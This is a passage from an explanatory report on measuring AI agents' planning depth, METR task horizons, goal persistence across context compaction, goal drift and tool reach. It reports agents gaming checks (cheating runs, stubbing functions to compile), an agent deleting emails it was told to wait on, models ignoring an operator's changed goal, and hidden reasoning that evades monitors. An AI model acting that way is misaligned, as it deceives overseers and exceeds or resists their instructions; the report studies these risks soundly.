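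As in chess, an agent may bring about a distant outcome without planning far ahead. A purchasing agent that slightly favoured one supplier in every order could, intentionally or not, make that supplier dominant after ten years while looking only one step ahead. Hanna and Ameisen note that a hidden goal may never produce a single revealing word that researchers can trace back from. They suggest tracing from broader behaviour, such as a refusal or a suggestion, which few researchers have tried.

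In these experiments, researchers also did not examine the internal activity of today's leading models. The open models had at most 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024. GPT-5.4 is the newest model tested, but its seven-step result is based only on its answers. The trend in Qwen-3 suggests that larger models plan further ahead, but the Llama result is a reason not to assume so. Testing this would require access to the activations of the leading commercial models, which for now is mostly limited to the companies that own them.

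## How long a task an AI agent can complete

A model that prepares only a few words ahead can still finish a long task if it writes down its plan and checks its work. To find out how long a task it can complete, researchers have to test it on tasks of different lengths and see where it starts to fail. METR, a non-profit organisation, does this and measures each task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model with a 50% task time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours.

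### Timing people and testing models

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) has tasks that take a person anywhere from one second to 16 hours. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it tests new models, describes how METR estimates the time a task takes people. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than the ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of one hour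 and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

METR then puts a model in a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, and has the model attempt every task in the main suite six times. On the original suite, each model made around eight attempts per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Each attempt has a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by cheating instead of doing the work, and rescore them.

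METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the successes and failures on all the tasks, to predict the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. On a logarithmic scale, going from one minute to two minutes is as big a step as going from one hour to two hours. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it is 80%.

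### Reading a horizon off the curve

On METR's original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Together, these two horizons determine the whole curve relating task length to the model's chance of success. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers, rounds the 50% horizon to 4 hours and 50 minutes.

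The odds of success (success divided by failure) are 1 at a 50% success rate, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. On a logistic curve with task length on a logarithmic scale, the odds change by the same factor whenever the length changes by the same factor. For Opus 4.5, the odds are 1 at 289 minutes and 4 at 27 minutes, so dividing the length by 10.7 multiplies the odds by 4. The odds for a task of *t* minutes are therefore (289/*t*)^0.585, which reaches 9 when *t* is about 7 minutes.

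A model that has an even chance on a five-hour task is therefore 90% reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes, and 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven seconds. The same formula gives it a 22% chance on a 40-hour task, so it can sometimes complete tasks longer than its horizon. The 99% and 40-hour figures extrapolate well beyond the points used to set the curve, so they are accurate only if the curve has the right shape.

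Opus 4.5's curve is fairly flat. Its 50% horizon is almost 11 times as long as its 80% horizon, compared with roughly 5 times in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method. A flat curve means that the time a task takes a person only loosely predicts whether the model will succeed. For example, METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

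### From thirty seconds to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates in round figures. The 50% horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The method paper estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024. Its later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), added OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

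In January 2026, METR moved to a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and to new testing software. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models on its original chart (METR, 2026). GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours and 17 minutes to about three and a half hours, and Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, to about 5 hours and 20 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Most of the new estimates were within the uncertainty of the old ones. Still, GPT-5 itself had not changed, so the choice of tasks and software can change a model's measured horizon by about half.

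In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps a second series for cybersecurity tasks, and by May 2026 its results were ahead of the earlier trend. AISI also calculated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, somewhat slower than METR's January figure for the 50% horizon.

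### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

To find a 50% horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models usually failed. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks had taken its contractors eight hours or less. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which, as Lee points out, left METR without a firm upper bound on what the model could do.

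The 95% confidence interval for the length of task Opus 4.6 can complete runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is this wide because the test suite has far fewer very long tasks than short or medium ones, and because the human completion times for the long tasks are more often guesses.

A few tasks can change a model's estimated horizon a lot. If the only evidence about a model's performance on long work comes from ten eight-hour tasks, and its curve is as flat as Opus 4.5's, its 50% horizon is 16 hours if it solves six of them, 34 hours if it solves seven, and 86 hours if it solves eight. METR fits its curve to every task at once, which makes the estimate more stable, but the top of the curve still depends on a few results. *How to game the METR plot* made this objection earlier, when only 14 tasks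 were in the range that determined the newest models' positions, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon significantly.

In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" and noted that its task suite could not reliably measure anything longer. In June its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The horizon is longer if those runs count as successes rather than failures, and because the suite has so few long tasks, the choice changed the estimate about 25-fold. METR did not consider these figures robust.

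*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published on 20 November. Citing MIT Technology Review, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither gives an uncertainty interval.

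If a week means about 40 hours, the figure equals the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours. The new tasks should make it easier to put upper and lower bounds on long horizons, but METR also needs to know how long the tasks take people, and timing even one person on a task of several weeks is slow and expensive.

### Horizons without written reasoning

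METR lets its agents write as much as they need to while they work. Other researchers have measured how long a task a model can complete without a chain of thought. They use the time a person would take on the same task to measure how much hidden computation the model can do, and latent planning would need this kind of computation. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that Opus 4.5 could solve half of the maths problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes, with no written reasoning.

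A larger study, *Think Fast*, followed in June 2026, and Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarise it in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They and their co-authors tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, general knowledge, tool use and questions about deception. They used prompts and fixed answer formats to stop the models from writing reasoning before answering.

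For each question, the researchers needed the average time a person takes with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks already had records of these times, and for others they ran small trials. For the rest, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to estimate the time after showing it examples of real human times. Because AI estimates are weak evidence of how long people take, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the questions with measured times, and the trend stayed roughly the same.

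A second measure required no people. It was the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, used in a successful attempt at a question. The model attempted each question eight times, and questions on which it never succeeded were dropped.

GPT-5.5's 50% horizon was about three minutes of human time, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's reasoning tokens. The horizon in human time had doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95% interval: 167 to 691 days), about half as fast as METR's original trend. Ward and colleagues say the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then have come from reasoning that models write out.

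The paper suggests that three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to comply with an instruction, or to judge whether it is being tested, but probably not enough for complex long-term reasoning about gaining power. It describes the figure as a lower bound, because models trained to reason in writing may be unused to answering at once, and because a model could learn to hide its reasoning inside harmless-looking text. However, questions that test factual recall raise the figure, since a model can answer them from memory with hardly any reasoning.

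Progress soon outpaced the trend. Extrapolating from their data, the researchers expected a time horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and about 25 minutes by 2030. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra, released in September 2026, has a time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour on the same questions, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. AISI, using only maths questions, estimated 30 minutes. Astra improved most on puzzles where each step depends on the one before. It also solved nearly everything in the suite, so this series, like METR's, cannot measure the most capable models well.

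How much a model can reason without writing matters more for the study of hidden plans than the growth in METR's horizon. The path-finding experiments suggested that models have to write down any plan longer than a few steps. If a model can, without writing anything down, do reasoning that would take a person half an hour, some plans that once had to appear in a transcript may no longer appear there. Ward and colleagues note that they measured what models could do without writing, and did not find that any model was hiding its reasoning.

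### Disputes over the tasks

The most common criticism of METR's horizon is that its tasks are too neatly defined. *How to game the METR plot* adds that many of the tasks that most affect the result were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies already train their models to do. A developer could raise its models' horizon by buying more training data for such tasks, without improving the models at anything else.

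METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and it warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do any eight-hour job. In its original paper, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance was substantially lower when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check. When METR applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, it found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels, though it warns that much of the data behind those comparisons is weaker.

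In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data that Google and OpenAI published about their own researchers' use of AI to calculate how long a task agents can complete 80% of the time. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, where the figure includes an allowance for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. By his estimate, the task lengths projected from METR's chart are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

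OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code for the systems that serve models to users (25%).

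For a rough comparison, METR's kind of curve can be fitted to each of OpenAI's two pairs of figures, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on the logarithmic scale. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon barely changes, from about 13 minutes to about 16. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the results suggest that agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

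October's figure of two hours is far shorter than the 40-hour working week reported for METR's new suite. Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to the problem, so its two-hour tasks are ones that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Naam cites an estimate that specialists who know a project can be up to ten times faster, so the same work would count as a shorter task inside OpenAI. The rest of the gap probably reflects messier work, though errors in either estimate could account for some of it.

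### Disputes over the human times and the success rate

A task's length in human time is itself an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. METR's method averages only the successful attempts. If three people give up on a task and one finishes in two hours, the task counts as a two-hour task, although it was harder than that. Including the failures lengthens the estimated task times and raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%. METR, however, thinks its times are too long because its contractors lack context.

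The uncertainty in human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend looks much more reliable than any one model's horizon. It is still untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they should and could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

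Other critics question whether human time is the right unit. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes METR's hope as a kind of universal benchmark that would rate any model on any task by how long the task takes a person. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested the underlying assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. He fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changed for tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost in a straight line outside that range.

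A tenfold jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the progress from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 falls in this easier range, so the chart probably overstates that progress relative to what came later. Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty, especially as new test suites add longer tasks.

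A 50% chance of success is a poor standard for most work, so critics ask why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. METR answers that this would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and time, and that a single broken task could distort the result. It also expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other. That may be true of METR's suite, but OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt it for everyday work. Even if two horizons grow at the same pace, one can remain eleven times shorter than the other.

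### Hours of work and distance to a goal

METR stresses that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can run by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they need fewer attempts and look up fewer things. An agent can also run for days on a task it never finishes. Developers cannot lengthen the horizon by adding up small jobs, either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many copies of an agent could divide them up.

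Task length is also separate from goal scope. An AI agent with a ten-minute horizon could fill in a pension form for a 20-year-old, who will draw the income fifty years later.

METR's task suite could not reveal whether an agent has goals that reach far in space or time. A program scores most of the tasks as soon as the agent stops, usually by checking the state of one computer. Between GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.6, the length of the tasks that a model could complete rose from 30 seconds to 12 hours, but the outcomes being scored stayed about as close to the agent's work in space and time.

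The horizon does give weak evidence about goals that reach only a short time ahead. METR's typical long task is the repair of a complex system, in which each fix uncovers a new fault that can be understood only by remembering the earlier ones. An agent that finishes such a task has worked towards the same end state for the whole run, which may last a few hours for a task that takes a person a week. Goal scope therefore depends on the agent's running time, which METR does not publish. Even the running time could overstate how far the agent looked ahead, since it may have fixed each fault as it appeared.

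Some of METR's newer tasks come closer to the problem because they can't be scored with a simple check. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed these tasks and was not surprised by the results. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and maths, where a program can check an answer at once. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Outcomes decades away are among the slowest to confirm, so developers have the least training signal for the goals that would make an agent's scope large.

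## How long an agent keeps its goal and its memory

Long tasks often produce more text than a language model can read at once, so an agent may have to keep its goal across several gaps in its memory to finish one. Goal persistence is how long an agent pursues the same goal, which can differ from how long the agent runs and how long information survives. A customer database can survive for ten years without any agent reading it. A help-desk agent can run for months and drop each goal when the customer leaves. An agent that saves a note, shuts down and finishes the job a month later has pursued one goal for a month but run for only a few minutes.

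### Where an agent stores its state

Everything in an agent's context window disappears when the session ends. If the window is nearly full before then, usually at 90–95%, most scaffolds ask the model to summarise its work, then delete the history and continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction, and it may happen many times in one session (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

Files and databases survive both compaction and the end of a session, but the agent can use them only if it knows they exist and reads them. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) distinguishes keeping information from being able to reconstruct and use it. The model's weights last longer still, and every instance shares them. Ordinary use does not change the weights, so they hold general tendencies, such as a wish to be helpful, but nothing the agent has learned while working.

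A hand-over is any point where an agent's work passes to a new context, whether through compaction, a new session or another agent taking over.

### What a summary leaves out

If the scaffold keeps only the summary, the agent loses whatever the summary omits. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary. The model then cannot determine which one took place. Summaries tend to drop exact figures, edge cases and exceptions to rules first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026).

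An agent can violate a restriction on its task when compaction drops that restriction from its context. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a user message told it to continue but authorised no deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. The agent was still working on the inbox, so checking only whether it remembered its task would have missed the problem.

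The agent in that experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open model much weaker than today's leading ones. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on jobs that ran for up to 6 or 10 hours. In one job, the agent had to rebuild a program from scratch without copying the original, going online or wrapping the original in new code. These three rules appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary left out about one of them and the tenth about two, although the scaffold's instructions were to keep constraints. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules on average, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

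Yet the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly depended on how often the scaffold compacted their context. Salle and colleagues explain that the goal was fixed and progress was saved on disk, so the agents could recover most of what they needed by rereading their files. The lost rules did not explain the cheating, which began before the first compaction.

In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of users' requirements about what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. Losing a restriction can widen an agent's goal without anyone asking for it or the agent choosing it. If an agent is told to tidy one folder and leave the others alone, but the summary keeps only "tidy", its goal now covers the whole disk.

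### The arithmetic of repeated hand-overs

Suppose each hand-over preserves the goal with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and a lost goal never returns. The goal survives *n* hand-overs with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about one half when *n* is 69. The halfway point comes after six or seven hand-overs if the probability is 0.9, and after 693 if it is 0.999. In the runs where Salle and colleagues compacted earliest, the GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions on average. At that rate an agent would reach 69 hand-overs within two days, so a 1% risk of losing the goal at each one would be serious in a project that lasts a week.

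The rules in the rebuilding job allow a rough check of the assumption of a constant probability. The summaries contained 69% of the rules after the first compaction, 36% after the tenth, 20% after the fifteenth and 12% after the thirtieth. If each compaction had preserved 69% of what remained, less than 3% would have been left after the tenth. The loss slows down, probably because the average combines fragile runs, which lose their rules almost at once, with robust runs, which account for most of the rules that survive. The mix of models also changes as the number of compactions grows, since some models compact more often than others. Half-lives calculated from the first few hand-overs could therefore be much too short for a robust model and much too long for a fragile one.

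An agent can also recover a lost goal. Suppose it has a 1% chance of losing the goal at each hand-over, but the goal is also written in a file. If the agent loses the goal, it has a 50% chance of rereading the file at each later hand-over. Over many hand-overs, the chance that the agent has its goal levels off at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01), or about 98%. The chance of recovering the goal can therefore matter more than the quality of the agent's summaries.

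### Goal drift under pressure

An agent can also stop pursuing a goal that is still in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this "goal drift" in *Technical Report* by having language models manage a simulated investment fund for 30 quarters. In the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, they gave an agent the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails from stakeholders that contained arguments for the other goal but no instruction to switch.

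The drift score compares the share of its budget an agent puts into suitable stocks under pressure with the share it puts in without pressure. An agent that puts in 80% without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. Agents whose prompt just stated the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Also telling agents that profit was their only goal and that they should ignore emissions nearly eliminated the drift.

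It did not help as much when the agents had to change course. In a second experiment, the researchers told them to pursue profits until the fund met a set condition, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks after as many as 64 quarters, or over 90,000 tokens, and its only error was sometimes failing to sell a few of the old ones.

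Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because their instructions were so far back in the text. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and drift was much lower. When they instead filled the phase with examples of the agent replying in meaningless strings, drift increased with the number of examples. They suspect that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. If they are right, the number of tokens an agent can process without drifting is a poor measure of persistence, because it depends on what the tokens contain.

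*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model kept to the profit goal for all 30 quarters except GPT-4o-mini, which was included for comparison. But many of the newer models continued GPT-4o-mini's mistakes when they took over from it after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. The models received GPT-4o-mini's complete history, and inheriting it caused more drift than 30 quarters of pressure did.

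How much drift a model inherits depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered fully from the drift in GPT-4o-mini's history. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is less likely to cause confusion than managing a portfolio.

Some drift may take an agent away from its operator's instructions and towards what training had already inclined it to do. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents were much more likely to break an instruction that went against security or privacy than one that protected security or privacy. The instruction and the pressure to break it were both in the context, so the difference presumably came from the model.

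### Shops that run for a month or a simulated year

The trading experiments lasted at most a few hundred pages of text. *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests longer runs by having an agent operate a simulated vending machine. Each job, such as ordering stock, is easy, but according to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), performance often deteriorates over a run of roughly two thousand messages. Vending-Bench 2 covers a full simulated year and adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent. Other tests simulate larger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026) lists a supermarket, a cross-border shop and up to four online stores that share a warehouse, as well as an arena in which several vending agents compete.

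These simulations score an agent mainly by the money it has at the end. A low balance can mean that the agent lost track of its goal or that it haggled badly. Arike and colleagues could tell these apart because they knew which stocks served which goal. A simulated year can take less than a year to run, since the simulator can move to the next day as soon as the agent finishes the current one.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, using real money and the name Claudius. Anthropic told it to make a profit, but it lost money. It had a tool for keeping notes, according to Willison's blog post *Project Vend*. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an update on the second phase, reports that in this first trial employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed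 to be a human in a blue blazer.

The instruction to make a profit was in Claudius's system prompt, so Claudius did not need to remember its goal for a month. But it failed to hold to that instruction when customers wanted something else. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that without strict guidelines such agents are often too friendly. Arike and colleagues similarly found that their emails caused the most drift when the messages presented abandoning the goal as a way to help someone.

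According to The Decoder, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 made a profit running shops in San Francisco, New York and London in the second phase, but people could still manipulate them and they made legal errors. The improvement came from new models and new tools together, so it does not show that the models became better at keeping a goal. Both models are at least about a year old, and Anthropic has since released several stronger ones.

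### Tests of memory across sessions

Most tests of long-term memory ask an agent questions about earlier conversations. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) lists several, including LongMemEval, with histories of about 115,000 tokens, and BEAM, with up to 10 million. Some models can now read a million tokens at once, so they can read an entire LongMemEval history without storing anything, but only a tenth of BEAM's longest.

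An agent can also fail by remembering too much. Memora, the benchmark in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), tests whether agents combine information from several sessions without using facts that later sessions have overturned. This is closer to what keeping a goal requires, since an agent that remembers last month's instruction but misses this month's correction will work towards the wrong outcome.

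A correct answer does not show that the agent will act on what it knows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could usually identify the right goal in Menon and colleagues' trading simulation but had trouble following it. MERIT, the benchmark introduced in *When Does Memory Help?*, therefore scores the final state of a simulated world, not what the agent says. In its hard tasks, a value changes between sessions, and the agent passes only if it acts on the latest one. An agent could pass all of these tests without keeping a goal of its own between sessions, because the user makes a new request each time.

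### Eleven days on one program

In May 2026, a group of Claude instances took 11 days to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code. Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he is not neutral, though his account includes a good deal that went wrong.

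The project had one goal for 11 days, but no single instance had to pursue it for that long. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the code, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. A second file recorded how each piece of data should be handled in Rust. About 50 automated workflows then divided the work into small jobs, with up to 64 instances working at once. Each instance received a file to translate or a list of errors to fix, and two others looked for faults in the result. Success meant passing Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks and do not depend on the language Bun is written in.

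Even with all this support, instances sometimes lost sight of the overall goal. When told to get every part of the code to compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which removed the errors but would have left Bun useless. This is a clear case of goal drift, which *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. Sumner noticed and changed the reviewers' instructions, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days and had Claude edit them when they went wrong.

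The guide, the tests, the workflows and Sumner therefore kept the goal in place. Deleting any one instance's context would have done almost no harm, but without the tests and Sumner, the 64 instances, though capable programmers, would probably have had no reliable idea of what they were working towards.

### Interrupting an agent to test its goal

In Levin's terms, persistence means reaching the same end despite interference, so the natural way to test it is to interfere with the agent. Some researchers already interrupt agents, but for other purposes. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) changes the details of a maths or programming problem while a model is solving it. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) sent agents a new message 60% of the way through 165 web tasks. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 tasks, compared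 with 22 without the message. This measures how well an agent adopts a changed goal. It gives little evidence of whether the agent would return to an old one, particularly since the agent kept its whole context.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tests whether summarizing or cutting an agent's history changes what it does next. Researchers stopped agents at a particular decision and gave them the full history, a summary or only the most recent part. In each case they sampled 24 possible next actions without carrying any out. Agents given a summary more often chose to keep working when the job was finished.

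A test of goal persistence could combine these methods:

1. Give the agent a goal that a program can check, and record every place where the goal is written down.
2. Partway through, copy the agent and its surroundings, so that every version starts from the same point.
3. Leave some copies alone. Interrupt others with an unrelated job, replace their context with a summary, delete their notes, or block the route they were taking.
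4. Run a control group with the same history but no mention of the goal.
5. Count how many copies in each group go on to pursue the goal.

The control group is needed because an agent may do the right thing without having the goal. If *u* is the success rate of the undisturbed copies, *d* that of the disturbed copies and *c* that of the controls, the persistence score is (*d* − *c*)/(*u* − *c*). The score is 1 if the disturbance made no difference and 0 if the disturbed copies did no better than agents that never had the goal. Wang and colleagues use a similar formula for constraints.

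In the inbox experiment, the agents obeyed the instruction to wait in all 100 sessions before compaction and in 70 afterwards, a raw success rate of 70%. The instruction was missing from 75 of the summaries, but in 47 of those sessions the agent still deleted nothing. If these 75 sessions serve as the control group, *c* is 0.63 and the score is only 0.2. The score rises to 0.3 if the upper limit is the 87% compliance that Wang and colleagues obtained by restating the instruction. These scores are only a rough illustration, but they show that a raw success rate can greatly exaggerate persistence. A proper control group would never have received the instruction, and sessions that lost it may differ in other ways from those that kept it.

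To turn the score into a duration, a researcher would increase the disturbance, with more compactions or longer interruptions, and report when the score falls below one half. The duration would be measured in compactions or hours, and would apply only to the kind of disturbance tested.

Removing one store at a time would also show what maintains the goal. If an agent recovers from losing its context but not from losing its notes, the goal was stored in the notes. If it loses its context, notes and instructions and still returns to pursuing the same outcome, the goal must come from its surroundings or its weights. Arike and colleagues studied only goals that came from a prompt, and they recommend studying goals that don't. Removing all three stores would be the most informative version of the test for an AI system with a hidden aim.

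The test also needs a case in which the agent ought to give up its goal. Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt partway through a run, replacing the profit goal with the emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profits. They would score very well on persistence, although their operator had told them to stop. An agent should return to its goal after a note is lost but drop it when someone with the authority to do so changes the instructions, so its persistence score should be high in the first case and low in the second.

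## How far agents act through tools and networks

One agent can keep the same goal for a month and change nothing outside one folder, while another affects several companies over a weekend. Kilometres are a poor measure of this difference in reach, because the same command can copy a file to a computer in the next room or to one on another continent, with only a fraction of a second's difference in arrival time. People who save a file to cloud storage often don't know which country it is stored in.

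Location data can also show where a tool was downloaded rather than where an agent's actions have effects. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, used internet addresses to locate downloads of tools for AI agents and found that about half came from the United States. Most downloads of one financial trading package came from Cyprus, but an agent using it may affect prices in a market elsewhere.

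Four other measures suit software better:

- Systems: how many machines, accounts and databases the agent can read or change.
- People and organisations: how many of them the agent's actions affect.
- Hand-offs: how many other people or programs have to accept something or pass it on before the effect happens.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the effect, and at what cost.

The number of hand-offs comes closest to a distance, because an effect can stop at each one. The four measures can rank the same actions differently. For example, an agent that deletes a dentist's only backup affects one system and one organisation, with no hand-offs, but nobody can undo it. An agent that misspells a word on a popular news site affects millions of readers, but an editor can fix it in a minute. None of the four measures captures the agent's control over what it reaches, which empowerment measures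 in bits.

### What an agent can reach and what it changes

An agent's potential reach is everything it could reach with the permissions it holds, and its realised reach is what its actions changed.

Agents' tools often have much broader permissions than a task requires. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in 2024. A small program called an MCP server offers the agent one or more tools, such as reading a calendar. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a warning in MCP's documentation that a server on a user's computer runs with the permissions of that user's account. A faulty or malicious calendar server could therefore open the user's tax returns. It can also be hard to list an agent's tools. The detector the paper evaluates looks for servers in the user's profile and misses those a developer has set up for a single project.

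Suppose a developer at a small firm asks an agent to fix the way an app displays dates. The agent uses her account, which gives it access to her laptop, the firm's code repository, a storage folder and the page where she publishes a free software package for handling dates. The storage folder contains a password for the firm's billing database. Forty other organisations install her package directly, and another 300 install a larger package that includes it. The agent's potential reach is five systems inside the firm and 340 organisations outside it. If it changes only one file on the laptop, its realised reach is one system.

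Now suppose the developer also asks the agent to update her package, and the new version contains a mistake. She withdraws it the next day. Each organisation has a 30% chance of installing an update within a day, and the maintainers of the larger package have a 30% chance of adopting it at once. About 12 of the 40 direct users install the faulty version, one hand-off away from the agent. The other 300 organisations are two hand-offs away, and about 90 of them install it if the maintainers adopt the update. Otherwise, none of the 300 gets it.

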